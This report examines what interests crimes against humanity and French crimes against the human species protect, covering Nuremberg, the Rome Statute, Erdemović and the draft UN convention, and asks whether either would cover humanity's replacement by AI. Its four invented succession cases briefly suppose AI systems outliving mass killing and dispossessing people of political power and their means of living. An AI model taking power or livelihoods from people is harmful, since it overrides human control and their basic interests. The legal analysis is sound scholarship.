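# Crimes Against Humanity and Crimes Against the Human Species: What Each Protects, and Whether Either Covers Replacement by AI

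## What does it mean for a crime to protect humanity?

Crimes against humanity are a category of international criminal law that covers murder, enslavement, torture, deportation and similar acts when they form part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population. The Allied powers first brought the charge before an international court at Nuremberg, after the Second World War, and the International Criminal Court in The Hague now has jurisdiction over such crimes. French law contains a separate and much less familiar category, crimes against the human species, which includes reproductive cloning. Both categories seem to protect something called humanity, but it may not be the same thing in each. The difference would matter if artificial intelligence ever replaced human beings, because that could conceivably happen without anybody committing a murder or a deportation. Whether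 either category could explain what is wrong with that outcome depends on older questions about what a crime is and whom it injures.

### Private wrongs, crimes and protected interests

Suppose a man steals his neighbour's bicycle. The neighbour has a private claim against him, so she can sue for the bicycle or its value, settle for less, or drop the matter. The theft is also a crime, and her wishes count for less in a criminal case. A prosecutor can bring one even if she has forgiven the thief, and a prison sentence would punish him without returning her bicycle.

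The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1963) relied heavily on this contrast in the epilogue to *Eichmann in Jerusalem*. She had reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, and objected when the prosecutor claimed to speak for six million dead accusers. Quoting the lawyer Telford Taylor, she held that a crime is an offence "primarily against the community whose law is violated". A civil suit compensates particular people for their losses, while a criminal trial repairs the public order that the offender disturbed. On her account, a murderer is tried because he broke the community's law, not because he deprived a family of its father and breadwinner.

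That explains who brings the case and why, but not what the law against murder is for. The obvious answer is that it is for keeping people alive. Criminal lawyers in the German tradition call the good or value that a prohibition exists to safeguard a *Rechtsgut*, in English a "legal good" or protected interest. The law of theft protects property, and the law of assault protects bodily integrity. Each of these interests belongs to someone, so it is easy to say who has lost what.

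Perjury is less straightforward, because a witness who lies in court may ruin somebody or, if the judge sees through the lie, leave nobody worse off. The law against perjury protects the administration of justice, which is a collective good. Ioanna Anastasopoulou, in a chapter of Bergsmo, Buis and Song's *Philosophical Foundations of International Criminal Law* (2022), explains that such a good has no individual bearer, that anyone can use it, and that nobody can divide it into shares. Damage to it still puts individuals at risk, since a false verdict may deprive someone of liberty, reputation or property, but no one can say in advance who that will be. Legal theorists disagree about how far such goods matter independently of individuals. Supporters of the "personal" theory accept a collective good only where it relates directly to the interests of specific individuals. Dualists treat it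 as a value in its own right, while agreeing that individuals benefit from it.

Who can waive a law's protection depends on who bears the interest it protects. If the owner of a bicycle gives it away, taking it is not theft. A patient can agree to an operation that would otherwise be an assault. But a litigant cannot give a witness permission to lie, even if the lie would hurt only the litigant, because the integrity of the courts is not hers to give up.

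Lawyers use the concept of a legal good in two ways. Some early theorists, including Karl Binding, used it to describe whatever the law in fact protects. A later, critical school also uses it to tell legislators which prohibitions they should not enact. Claus Roxin, a prominent member of that school, defined legal goods in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny* as all the circumstances and purposes that individuals need to develop freely and exercise their basic rights, and that a state built on this aim needs to function. He concluded that a criminal prohibition is illegitimate if the conduct it forbids impairs neither the free development of individuals nor the social conditions that development requires.

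Roxin's examples show how much criminal law the test would rule out. Until 1969, Germany punished private, consensual homosexual acts between adults, although they interfere with nobody's development. When Roxin wrote, it was still an offence in Germany for a doctor to take a kidney from a healthy volunteer who wanted to give it to a stranger. The Federal Constitutional Court had accepted that rule as a way of protecting people from harming themselves. Roxin could find no legal good that it protected, since the donor agreed and no one else lost anything.

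In 2008, however, the same court upheld the German offence of incest between siblings and held that the doctrine of legal goods places no limits on the legislature. As Roxin complained, it then looked for legal goods that the offence might protect. Other critics think the concept is too vague to limit anything; the American scholar Markus Dubber called Roxin's version "rather toothless". The concept works better as a way of asking what a prohibition is for than as a test of whether the prohibition should exist. Even so, Roxin's definition usefully challenges anyone who wants the criminal law to protect humanity, because it starts from the individual, and it is far from obvious that the survival of a species could qualify as a legal good.

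### Humanness and humankind

In *A Theory of Crimes Against Humanity*, the legal philosopher David Luban (2004) distinguishes two meanings of "humanity" in the phrase "crime against humanity". It can mean humanness, the quality of being human, which is the value the crime injures. Or it can mean humankind, all human beings taken together, which is the party with an interest in punishing the crime. In a prosecution for theft, by contrast, the injured interest is called property and the prosecuting party is called the People, the Crown or the state.

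A crime can give all of humankind reason to want it punished without attacking anyone's humanness, and the reverse is also possible. Large-scale environmental destruction can damage everyone on earth, so humankind has every reason to want it punished. But a woman whose fishing grounds collapse as a result is made worse off without being treated as less than human. A lone sadistic murderer may deny his victim's humanness as completely as any camp guard did, yet the local courts can deal with him, and people on other continents have no special claim to see him punished.

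A theory of crimes against humanity must explain which part of being human these crimes attack and why repressing them is everyone's concern. Luban meant his theory, that the crimes attack people's nature as political animals, to explain both.

The philosopher Christopher Macleod drew almost the same distinction but gave humankind a different role. *Ontological Crimes Against Humanity* (Santilli, 2011) reports that he took seriously the idea of humankind as a *grand-être*, a single collective being with interests that a crime can damage. Humankind in this sense is the victim, whereas in Luban's sense it resembles the public in whose name a prosecutor acts. Judges at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia wrote of "humanity as a victim" in *Erdemović*, but in *Kupreškić* they pointed to a set of basic rights belonging to human beings, whose infringement may amount to a crime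 against humanity.

It is easy to understand why a community would have an interest in punishing a wrong done to one of its members. But for the community to be the victim, it must have lost something itself, and showing that all people together can lose anything beyond what each of them loses takes a further argument.

"Humanity" can also mean humaneness, that is, kindness or compassion, but this sense mostly causes confusion. Atadjanov (2022), in *The Concept of Humanity in International Criminal Law*, lists it as benevolence, beside humankind, humanness and human nature, and observes that neither international legal documents nor case law supply an accepted definition of "humanity". He concludes that crimes against humanity attack humanness, and human nature can be grouped with it here. The drafters of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, encouraged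 the benevolence reading by adding "other inhumane acts" to their list of offences. But cruelty is a poor guide to what makes these crimes special. Santilli notes that the suffering they cause is sometimes no worse than the suffering caused by lawful acts of war. A protected interest is also something that a victim or the public stands to lose, so humaneness, a virtue that the perpetrator lacks, is the wrong sort of thing to be one.

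### The German translation

A German translator has to choose between two words for "humanity". *Menschheit* means humankind, while *Menschlichkeit* can mean the quality of being human but in everyday use also means kindness. The German version of the Nuremberg Charter, under which the Allies tried the leading Nazis, uses *Verbrechen gegen die Menschlichkeit*, and German legislators kept that phrase in the *VStGB*, the country's code of crimes against international law. They could have used *Menschheit*, as United Nations translators did for "mankind" in the title of the International Law Commission's *Entwurf eines Strafgesetzbuchs der Verbrechen gegen den Frieden und die Sicherheit der Menschheit* (1996), a draft code of international crimes.

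Arendt thought the Nuremberg translation was a disaster. To her, it suggested that the Nazis had merely lacked human kindness, which she called "the Understatement of the Century". She had already formed this view before the Eichmann trial opened. In a February 1961 letter to her friend and mentor, the philosopher Karl Jaspers, she discussed how to translate the old Latin term for an enemy of the human race and insisted on a crime against humanity rather than against humanness (quoted in Luban, 2011, *Hannah Arendt as a Theorist of International Criminal Law*).

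Arendt's complaint is fair if *Menschlichkeit* means kindness, but less clearly so if it means humanness, because her own account seems to need that idea. She thought the French prosecutor François de Menthon's phrase "crime against the human status" was a more accurate name for the offence, and she described genocide as an attack on human diversity, a feature of that status without which the word "mankind" would have no meaning. But she also wrote that the perpetrators must face trial for violating the order of mankind, which exists among all people and is not something each person has, as a status is. So although she wanted *Menschheit* in the name of the crime, her explanation draws on both senses. Manske's title, *Verbrechen gegen die Menschlichkeit als Verbrechen an der Menschheit*, presents the crime against *Menschlichkeit* as also a crime against *Menschheit*, and that may be the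 most natural way to read Arendt too.

### The species as a third candidate

*Menschheit* is also ambiguous. In a radio interview before the trial, Jaspers credited Arendt with the distinction between the two German terms and explained that crimes against *Menschheit* threaten the very existence of humankind. He had in mind a future in which states could copy the murder of the Jews on a scale of hundreds of millions. In *Über den Begriff „Verbrechen gegen die Menschheit“*, Morinaga (2013) follows the exchange between the two philosophers and extends the idea beyond what either had said, applying it to the French ban on reproductive cloning. He concedes that cloning does not attack human diversity in the way that genocide does. He still classes it as a crime against *Menschheit* because, he argues, it denies the unity within that diversity by holding on to one particular individual.

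Cloning a child is very different from what happened at Auschwitz, and the argument is hard to follow. Cloning would not kill or persecute the child, and it would not destroy a people. If it injures anything beyond the child herself, the injury presumably concerns how human beings descend from one another. Human descent may therefore be a third candidate for what a crime against humanity might injure, besides humanness and humankind.

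Humankind, in the sense of all the people now alive, is distinct from the human species, which is a line of descent. Writers often treat the two as the same. Macleod, as Santilli reports, explains the collective sense of "humanity" as the species to which we all belong. Practically everyone alive today will be dead in about a hundred and twenty years, but the species *Homo sapiens* need not be worse off if enough of them have had children. The line could also end with the present generation even if every member of it lived to ninety in perfect comfort. Over enough generations, a species can also change into a different one without any individual undergoing the change.

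This gives two views of what would be wrong with the end of humanity. In the humanity frame, the wrong is attacking the humanness of actual people, while in the species frame it is ending or altering the species, regardless of who else is harmed. Humankind does not fit neatly into either frame. As the party that demands punishment, it could be the basis for both kinds of prohibition. If it is a victim in its own right, we must also decide whether it is harmed as a set of people or as a line of descent.

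### Four ways for humanity to give way

AI succession, the passing of humanity's place and future to AI systems, could in principle come about by force, by drift or by choice. Four cases, invented for this report and not meant as predictions, help to distinguish these routes.

- In the killing case, someone or something kills all or nearly all people, and AI systems remain.
- In the dispossession case, people lose political power and their means of living to AI systems, and their numbers dwindle under that pressure.
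- In the childless case, everyone lives a full life and freely has no children. AI systems inherit the world.
- In the altered-descendants case, people freely modify their descendants, or merge them with machines, until none of them is *Homo sapiens*.

The injured people in the first two cases are easy to identify. The dead have lost their lives, and the dispossessed have lost property, security and a say in how they are governed. Roxin's definition plainly covers these interests.

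In the last two cases, no present person seems to be wronged. Everyone in the childless case lives a whole life and gets the future they chose, and the children they do not have never exist, so they cannot be deprived of anything. In the altered-descendants case, later beings might complain, but most of them would never have existed if their ancestors had chosen differently, so it is hard to say that the choice harmed them. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It is most serious for anyone who holds a person-affecting view, on which an act is wrong or bad only if it is wrong or bad for some particular person.

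The rule about consent makes it even harder to identify a wrong. If the interests at stake are individual, the people who hold them have waived them. If the interest is collective, like the administration of justice, no single person can waive it, but it is much less clear whether every living person together can. Anyone who still believes a wrong has occurred in these two cases has to say what interest it injures and whose interest that is.

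## What do the Nuremberg Charter and the Rome Statute prohibit?

The treaties that define crimes against humanity list prohibited acts and describe the circumstances that make those acts international crimes. They do not state which interest the crime injures or whose interest it is, so readers have to infer both. The history of the name helps only a little, because the lawyers and diplomats who chose it gave few reasons for their choice.

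### From the Armenian massacres to Nuremberg

In the spring of 1915 the Ottoman Empire was deporting and killing its Armenian subjects. In May, France, Britain and Russia issued a joint declaration against these "crimes of Turkey against humanity and civilization" and announced that they would hold members of the Ottoman government personally responsible. Russia had first proposed "Christianity" instead of "humanity", but France and Britain both ruled large Muslim populations and wanted a word that would not offend them. The three governments therefore used "humanity" as a more inclusive name for the wronged party, and nobody seems to have had a theory of what it meant.

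In 1919 an Allied commission recommended that the victors of the First World War prosecute offences against "the laws of humanity" as well as ordinary war crimes. Its American members, Secretary of State Robert Lansing and the international lawyer James Brown Scott, objected. They thought courts could try violations of the laws and customs of war because treaties and long practice had made those laws reasonably definite. But they saw "no fixed and universal standard of humanity", and thought a judge who claimed to apply one would be consulting his own conscience. The Treaty of Versailles left out the laws of humanity. A treaty of 1920 would have obliged the Ottoman government to hand over those responsible for the massacres, but it never came into force.

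The phrase "crimes against humanity" returned in the summer of 1945, when the four main Allied powers met in London to draft the Nuremberg Charter. Robert Jackson, a justice of the US Supreme Court, led the American delegation. Late in the negotiations, he made the phrase the heading for a class of offences that earlier drafts had listed as atrocities and persecutions. He told the other delegations that an eminent scholar of international law had suggested the headings. Historians generally identify the scholar as Hersch Lauterpacht of Cambridge, but the conference records contain no explanation of what either man meant by "humanity". Any claim that the phrase originally referred to humanness, or to humankind, is therefore a guess.

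### Article 6(c) and the state's own people

Article 6(c) of the Charter defined crimes against humanity, which partly answered Lansing and Scott. The definition covered murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation and "other inhumane acts" against any civilian population, before or during the war, and persecution on political, racial or religious grounds.

Most of these acts were already war crimes when an occupying army committed them against the inhabitants of an occupied country. A German official who sent a Polish Jew to a concentration camp in 1941 broke the laws of war, but one who sent a German Jew to the same camp did not, because international law at the time largely left a state's treatment of its own people to that state. The words "any civilian population" extended the article to acts against a state's own people. The article also applied whether or not the acts broke the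 domestic law of the country concerned. Otherwise the Nazis could have pleaded that they were obeying the laws they had passed, which authorised much of what they did to German Jews.

Jackson was uneasy about how far this would reach. He told the conference that a government's treatment of its own inhabitants was not ordinarily the business of other governments, and admitted that the United States sometimes treated its minorities unfairly. He argued that the Allies were entitled to intervene because the persecution of the Jews had been part of a plan to wage an illegal war. Under the Charter, a crime against humanity therefore had to be connected with another crime that the tribunal could try. A semicolon in the English text at first seemed to confine this condition to persecution. In October 1945 the Allies signed a protocol that replaced the semicolon with a comma, which extended the condition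 to murder and the other acts. The judges found the persecution of German Jews before 1939 horrible, but declined to hold that it fell under Article 6(c) because the prosecution had not proved the connection.

The link with war gives other states a reason to intervene, but it explains poorly why the acts are wrong. A Jewish shopkeeper beaten to death in Berlin in 1938 suffered the same thing as one beaten to death in 1940. Later drafters dropped the link, and a prosecutor at the International Criminal Court can now charge someone with crimes against humanity for acts committed in peacetime.

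### The elements of Article 7

Article 7 of the Rome Statute, which states adopted in 1998, covers murder, extermination, enslavement, deportation, unlawful imprisonment, torture, rape and other grave sexual violence, persecution, enforced disappearance, apartheid and other inhumane acts (International Criminal Court, 2021). These are crimes against humanity only when they are part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population and the perpetrator knows about the attack. If a police officer shot and killed a villager outside such an attack, any country would treat it as murder, and the case would normally stay in that country's courts.

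An "attack" here is a course of conduct in which people repeatedly commit acts on the list. It need not be military, according to the International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), which breaks each offence into its parts to assist the judges. A police campaign of arrests and torture would qualify. The attack must be either widespread or systematic, but the Statute defines neither word. In its suggestions for a new United Nations convention, Mexico proposes defining "widespread" by the scale of the attack and the number of people affected, and "systematic" by the organised nature of the violence and the improbability of its occurring at random. The officer's own part in the attack need not be large or organised, and can be a single shot.

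The target must be a civilian population, so a battle between two armies does not count. The population can include the perpetrator's fellow citizens, as under the 1945 Charter. In *Kunarac* (2002), appeal judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that civilians must be the primary object of the attack, not its incidental victims. They also held that the attackers need not target everyone who lives in the area, as long as they target enough people to show that the attack is directed at the population.

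The definition of an attack also requires that the conduct follow or further the policy of a state or an organisation. Under the *Elements of Crimes*, the state or organisation must actively promote or encourage the attack. A footnote allows that, in exceptional circumstances, a deliberate failure to act can be enough if it is consciously aimed at encouraging the attack, but a policy cannot be inferred from a government's inaction alone. The article probably would not cover a famine that officials negligently fail to relieve, but it might cover one that they let continue because they want the people in a rebel province to die.

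Judges have disagreed about the policy requirement. In *Kunarac*, the Yugoslavia tribunal found that customary international law did not require a policy. The Rome Statute does require one, but it doesn't specify what kind of organisation can have one. When the International Criminal Court authorised an investigation into the violence that followed Kenya's 2007 election, two of the three judges thought a group qualified if it was capable of acts that infringe on basic human values. The third, Hans-Peter Kaul, dissented because he thought the organisation must resemble a state. This disagreement matters a good deal to anyone who thinks that crimes against humanity are special because governments commit them.

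Finally, the accused must know of the attack, but need not know all its characteristics or the details of the plan behind it. The Statute's general rule on intent also applies: people intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009 the court's judges held, in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, that foreseeing a possible consequence and accepting the risk is not enough. So someone who knowingly risks a great many deaths, but neither means to cause them nor expects them, lacks the state of mind that Article 7 normally requires.

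### Extermination, enforced sterilisation and other inhumane acts

Extermination is the listed act that looks most like a crime against a collective. Under the Statute it includes imposing conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", for example by cutting off food and medicine. The victims need not belong to any particular nation or religion, and there is no upper limit on their number. But the *Elements of Crimes* require that the perpetrator killed one or more people, and that this was, or was part of, a mass killing of members of a civilian population. An official who starves a besieged district has not committed extermination if everyone survives, though he may have committed another crime on the list. The definition uses the population to measure the scale of the killing, and leaves open whether a population that perishes loses anything besides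 the lives of its members.

Enforced sterilisation concerns reproduction, but its definition refers to individual victims rather than a group's future. It means depriving one or more persons of their biological capacity to reproduce, without medical justification and without their genuine consent. Consent obtained by deception is not genuine, and birth control whose effects are not permanent in practice does not count. According to the Case Matrix Network, an organisation that provides legal resources on international crimes, the Rome Statute was the first instrument to list enforced sterilisation as a crime against humanity. Earlier case law was limited, and dealt with so-called medical experiments on prisoners of war and civilians during the Second World War.

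The role of consent in this definition suggests that the protected interest is each person's control over their own body and fertility. A voluntary vasectomy prevents as many future births as a sterilisation forced by the state, but only the man sterilised by force is a victim. If the definition were meant to protect the size of the next generation, it would be odd to let individuals waive that protection.

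Forced pregnancy is a slightly harder case, because it is the only offence in Article 7 whose definition mentions the make-up of a population. It means unlawfully confining a woman who was forcibly made pregnant, with the intent of affecting a population's ethnic composition or of carrying out other grave violations of international law. A court may therefore have to consider what sort of children the perpetrator wanted to be born. But the definition does not require the intent to affect ethnic composition, and even where a prosecutor proves it, the offence is against the confined woman. The article does not make it criminal to change a population's composition by other means, such as marrying or moving.

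A prosecutor charging an act that the lists don't name would use the last item, "other inhumane acts". The drafters of 1945 and 1998 both wanted to cover cruelties they had not thought of. For example, the Special Court for Sierra Leone treated forced marriage as an inhumane act in 2008, and the International Criminal Court did the same in 2021 when it convicted Dominic Ongwen, a commander in a Ugandan rebel army, although neither court's statute names forced marriage.

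However, the clause is narrower than it sounds. The International Criminal Court requires proof that the act caused great suffering or serious injury to someone's body or mental or physical health, and that it was similar in character to the other acts on the list. Under Article 22 of the Statute, judges must also construe every definition strictly, not extend it by analogy, and resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. This responds to the worry Lansing and Scott had in 1919, because a judge may not decide that some novel practice offends humanity and then convict people for it.

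### Genocide and its four kinds of group

Genocide is more plausibly an offence against a collective as such than any crime against humanity is. In 1946 the UN General Assembly called it "a denial of the right of existence of entire human groups", and compared it with homicide, which denies an individual's right to live. The Assembly also noted that humanity loses a group's cultural and other contributions when the group disappears. The prohibition thus protects the existence of the group, and the loss to humankind as a whole is secondary.

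Article 6 of the Rome Statute lists five acts that amount to genocide if the perpetrator means to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". The acts are killing members of the group, causing them serious bodily or mental harm, inflicting destructive living conditions on the group, imposing measures intended to prevent births within it, and forcibly transferring its children to another group. A single killing committed with intent to destroy the group can be genocide if it forms part of a manifest pattern of similar conduct, whereas extermination requires mass death.

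Humankind is not one of the four kinds of group protected by the definition of genocide. Nor are political groups, although the General Assembly's resolution had mentioned them. Each of the four kinds separates some people from others, and genocide has historically involved people in one group trying to eliminate those in another. Killing everybody would destroy every nation and religion, so a prosecutor might argue that a person who intends to destroy all groups must intend to destroy each of them. But the words "as such" are usually taken to mean that the perpetrator targets people because of their membership, and a killer who was indifferent to which groups his victims belonged to would have a plausible defence. No court has had to decide this question.

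The Rome Statute comes closest to protecting a line of descent where it prohibits measures intended to prevent births within a group. These can include enforced sterilisation and, in principle, milder measures. The *Elements of Crimes* require that the perpetrator imposed the measures on at least one member of the group, so a group's ceasing to reproduce is not in itself an offence under the Statute.

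The accused must be a human being, whatever the crime charged. Article 25 gives the court jurisdiction over natural persons, and Article 26 excludes anyone who was under eighteen at the time of the alleged crime. The court cannot try a company, a government or a machine, but it can try the people who run or use them. The proposed UN convention would go a little further. The draft on which Mexico comments would have each state provide for the liability of legal persons such as companies, where appropriate and subject to its own law. That liability could be criminal, civil or administrative.

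### Humanity as the victim in *Erdemović*

The strongest judicial support for treating humanity itself as a victim comes from the case of Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army. In July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica, his unit shot hundreds of Bosnian Muslim men and boys at a farm near Pilica. He estimated that he had killed about seventy of them. He said he refused at first and took part only because he would otherwise have been shot. The Yugoslavia tribunal charged him with a crime against humanity and, as an alternative, a war crime. He pleaded guilty to the crime against humanity.

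In November 1996, the trial judges sentenced Erdemović to ten years in prison. In their judgment, they described crimes against humanity as serious acts of violence that harm what is most essential to human beings, such as life, liberty and dignity. They argued that these crimes transcend the individual, because "when the individual is assaulted, humanity comes under attack and is negated", which is why they referred to humanity as a victim.

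The sentence only weakly supports the species frame, although it is often quoted in support of it. The judges described humanity as coming under attack through an assault on an individual, and they gave no example in which humanity is injured but no individual is. "Negated" also makes more sense if "humanity" means humanness rather than humankind, because shooting seventy men can be a way of denying that they were fully human but does not negate humankind.

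On appeal in October 1997, Judges Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah used this idea to help decide whether Erdemović had understood his guilty plea. In a joint separate opinion, they concluded that he had not, because nobody had made it clear to him that he was admitting to the graver of the two charges. They considered a crime against humanity graver than a war crime because of what each prohibition covers. The rules on war crimes cover what a perpetrator does to an immediate protected object, such as a prisoner, while those on crimes against humanity cover his conduct towards the immediate victim and also "towards the whole of humankind". A majority of the appeal judges agreed that the plea was uninformed. Erdemović then pleaded guilty to the war crime instead, for the same shootings, and was sentenced to five years in prison.

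If humankind were an additional victim, one would expect the crime against humanity to be the more serious, as the two judges maintained. Judge Haopei Li disagreed, because he thought the gravity of an act depends on the act itself, whatever the prosecutor calls it. The tribunal's appeals chamber later took a similar view in the *Tadić* sentencing appeal of January 2000, finding no distinction in law between the seriousness of the two kinds of crime. This suggests that the court was unwilling to increase a sentence on humankind's account, though it does not refute the claim that humankind has an interest in the matter.

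### Negotiations on a United Nations convention

States now have a chance to rewrite the definition of crimes against humanity. There are special treaties on genocide, apartheid, torture, slavery and enforced disappearance, but Wetzel points out in *In Ergänzung zu Rom* (2026) that there is no treaty that deals exclusively and comprehensively with crimes against humanity. In 2008 a group of academics and other experts began a project to fill this gap. Official work followed and led to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention and Punishment of Crimes Against Humanity, with commentaries* (2019), which states failed to take forward for five years. In December 2024 the General Assembly agreed to hold a conference in 2028 and 2029 to negotiate a treaty.

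A preparatory committee met in New York in January 2026. Governments had until the end of April to propose amendments, and the UN published their proposals in June. When the General Assembly's legal committee debated the project on 12 and 13 October, more than eighty states spoke, some on behalf of groups. The preparatory committee is due to meet again in April 2027, with a single text that combines the draft articles and the proposed amendments.

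The draft keeps the Rome Statute's definition almost unchanged, so the amendments are the best guide to what governments think is missing from it. *Widening the Crime, Narrowing the Machinery* (Raman, 2026) surveyed all sixty-four documents, which came from sixty-two states and other entities. The article on the definition attracted more amendments than any other, and almost all of them would add prohibited acts. Five submissions would add forced marriage. Others would add the slave trade, gender apartheid, starvation, or reproductive violence comparable in gravity to the sexual offences already listed. Only China and Brazil proposed a cut, in both cases to "other inhumane acts".

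None of the additions that Raman lists concerns future generations, the human species or AI. In the Rome Statute's preamble, the parties declare that they are establishing the court for the sake of "present and future generations", but the phrase creates no offence. At the committee's first session, the World Future Council, a non-governmental organisation, urged delegates to judge legal decisions by their impact on future generations. It used this principle to argue for stronger prevention and for the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, not for a new crime with future people as its victims.

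Raman's survey makes it less likely that the omission simply reflects caution about expanding the criminal law. The proposed convention would have no court of its own, so each new act mostly enlarges what a state's own prosecutors can do. Governments readily proposed new acts because these committed them to little. They were far more reluctant to accept a body that could monitor them, and only Portugal and the Nordic countries drafted designs for one. Proposing a crime against future generations would have committed governments to about as little as the other new acts did. Still, around two thirds of UN members filed nothing, and the procedure invited amendments to an existing text, which favours small changes over new ideas about whom the crime injures.

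Humankind figures in the negotiations as the party that wants these crimes stopped. Pezzano (2026) argues in *The collective dimension of the obligation to prevent crimes against humanity* that states must fulfil part of their duty of prevention together, and wants the convention to recognise the powers of UN bodies to act. The Nordic countries would let an expert committee bring urgent cases to the General Assembly, arguing that such crimes concern the international community as a whole. Other governments resist, with Japan proposing to delete the general paragraph on the obligation to prevent as redundant and Iran proposing to reduce cooperation to something that states "may consider". All sides seem to assume that there are people under attack, and they disagree about who may intervene.

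### The people the definitions presuppose

All of Article 7 depends on that assumption. Murder requires someone who has died, and torture requires someone in the perpetrator's custody or control. Persecution and apartheid concern groups, but a prosecutor has to show that the perpetrator deprived actual members of their rights or treated them inhumanely. The contextual elements do not add another kind of victim. An attack on a population consists of many acts on the list, so it cannot take place unless someone commits those acts against members of the population. The policy must be to commit such an attack, and the perpetrator must know of the attack.

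The prosecutor must be able to identify actual people whom the accused killed, confined or injured, though their names may be unknown, as they often are with mass graves. Children who were never conceived do not count as victims. If a state has sterilised women by force, the prosecutor can call the women as witnesses and describe what officials did to them. The children they would have had may help to show how much the women lost, but they do not appear in the charge as further victims. If the women had freely chosen the operation, there would be no charge.

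## What part of being human do crimes against humanity attack?

Ordinary murder also has victims, so the deaths and injuries in a crime against humanity cannot by themselves explain its name. François de Menthon's phrase "crimes against the human status" suggests that the perpetrators also damage their victims' standing as human beings. But the phrase does not explain what that standing is or how one person could damage another's.

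Later writers have said that crimes against humanity attack dignity, a bundle of five qualities, people's need to live under a government, or the differences between people. The choice determines how widely the concept applies. If each person has human status separately, an act that leaves everyone's status intact is not a crime against humanity, whatever else it ends. Differences between people are harder to attribute to individuals, so Arendt's account, which relies on them, might apply more widely than the others.

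### Dignity and basic rights

Renzo (2012), in *Crimes Against Humanity and the Limits of International Criminal Law*, explains the damage in terms of human rights. He relies on the traditional view that people have these rights simply because they are human, and would have them even in a state of nature, with no government to recognise them. On this view, people have human rights because of their dignity, and the rights protect that dignity by limiting what others may do to them. A torturer treats his victim as if she lacked protections that every human being has, and to that extent as if she were not human. Renzo takes this idea from the philosopher Jean Hampton, who held that some acts "morally injure" people by representing their value as lower than it is.

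On this account, the victim keeps her status, dignity and rights throughout, and the torturer wrongs her because she has them. Denying her status is closer to contradicting it than to removing it. A guard who tortures prisoners only because it is his job therefore denies their status as fully as one who thinks they are vermin.

Renzo limits crimes against humanity to violations of basic rights, such as the rights to life and bodily integrity, which people need for a minimally decent life. Without this limit, an employer who withheld holiday pay could absurdly be charged with a crime against humanity, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights includes a right to paid holidays. Renzo also exempts justified acts. A health officer who rightly detains an infectious traveller acts against the traveller's right to liberty, but does not treat him as if he had none.

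Renzo thinks the law should drop the requirement that a crime against humanity be part of a widespread or systematic attack. He would count a single rape or murder. His argument borrows the philosopher Antony Duff's view that crimes are wrongs for which people must answer to the other members of a community they belong to. A lecturer who misses a funding deadline, for example, answers to his department but not to his family. According to Renzo, the duty not to steal depends on living in a society with a system of property, so a thief answers to that society. People owe one another the duty not to rape as human beings, and it would hold in any society or none, so a rapist answers to all of humanity as well as to his fellow citizens.

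This makes the category very broad. Renzo replies that the present law fits poorly with the idea of human rights, which protect each person as an individual. A woman tortured by a police officer acting on his own initiative may suffer exactly what a camp prisoner suffers, but only the prisoner is the victim of an international crime against humanity. This is a fair complaint about what the law covers, but lawyers adopted the term for something they thought different from ordinary murder. If every murder qualified, they would need a new term for the crimes committed in the camps. Renzo grants that a rival account, which focuses on the abuse of state power, largely fits the legal concept as it has developed since Nuremberg, so his own account is better read as a proposal to change the concept.

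It requires a person whose rights somebody violates, though that person need not be alive at the time of the act. Suppose a company buries poison that leaks out 150 years later. The people it kills will have a right to life, even though none of them exist when the company buries it. In the childless case, no such person ever exists. Everybody who lives has their basic rights fully protected, and people who choose not to have children violate nobody's rights.

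The altered-descendants case is more awkward because there will be somebody. If people have human rights simply because they are human, descendants who are not *Homo sapiens* might have none, however closely they resembled us in thought and feeling. That is hard to believe, and the natural solution is to base dignity on something other than species membership. Duff's *Crimes Against Humanity and Hostes Generis Humani* treats "fellow human being" as a basic moral concept, but notes that followers of Kant would replace it with "rational agent", and followers of Bentham with any being that can feel pleasure and pain. Either substitute could protect the descendants, but neither would give anyone a reason to mind that they had stopped being *Homo sapiens*.

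### Five elements of humanness

Atadjanov adopts Renzo's account of dignity but treats dignity as only one of five elements of humanness. Two others are freedom, which Kant considered the one original right everyone has by virtue of being human, and reason, which distinguishes people from other creatures. The remaining two are humaneness, an active goodwill towards mankind, and a civilised attitude, which people acquire through education and which connects them with everyone else. Some other crimes may attack one or more of these elements, but Atadjanov thinks crimes against humanity attack all five.

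The civilised attitude has an older source. In 1947 the German lawyer and philosopher Gustav Radbruch found education, kindness and dignity in Cicero's idea of *humanitas*. He argued that the Nazi regime had offended against all three by destroying human culture, acting cruelly and dishonouring human dignity, and that such crimes attack *Menschheit*, humankind as a whole. Culture stands out because its destruction does not always require a living victim. Soldiers can burn a library after all its readers have died, though somebody still has to burn it. In the childless case, the libraries can stay standing with nobody left to read the books.

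Education and goodwill are hard to describe as things a perpetrator takes from his victims. A massacre shows that the killers lack goodwill, but it removes their victims' goodwill only by killing them. A newborn has no education and cannot yet reason, so it is hard to see how her killer could attack all five elements in her, yet babies can clearly be victims of these crimes. Atadjanov could reply that a baby has the full status of a human being and will develop the elements later, but then that status would not consist of the elements.

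He also makes the more ambitious claim that humanness is a legal good in Roxin's sense, and therefore something the criminal law may protect. The argument runs as follows:

1. A legal good is a condition or purpose necessary for individuals to develop freely, for them to realise their fundamental rights, or for a state built on those two aims to function.
2. Individuals cannot develop freely without freedom. They have freedom by virtue of their humanness, so humanness is a condition of free development.
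3. Fundamental rights rest on human dignity and exist to secure it. Dignity is part of humanness, so the realisation of those rights has humanness as its purpose.
4. Under a liberal social contract, people set up the state so that they can live together in peace and freedom. The state has to pursue the first two aims to make this possible, so it needs humanness too.

The second and third steps show at most that freedom and dignity are legal goods, which few people would dispute, not that the whole bundle of elements is a legal good. Similarly, a cyclist needs her bicycle's wheels, but it does not follow that she needs its bell. Atadjanov answers that the elements are inseparable because crimes against humanity attack every one of them, but this assumes the account of the crimes that he wanted to support.

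Even a repaired version of the argument would justify protecting humanness for the sake of individuals, who need it to develop, exercise their rights and live together in a state. If there were no individuals left, nobody would need it. The argument therefore gives no basis for treating the survival of the species as a legal good.

### State power turned against its own people

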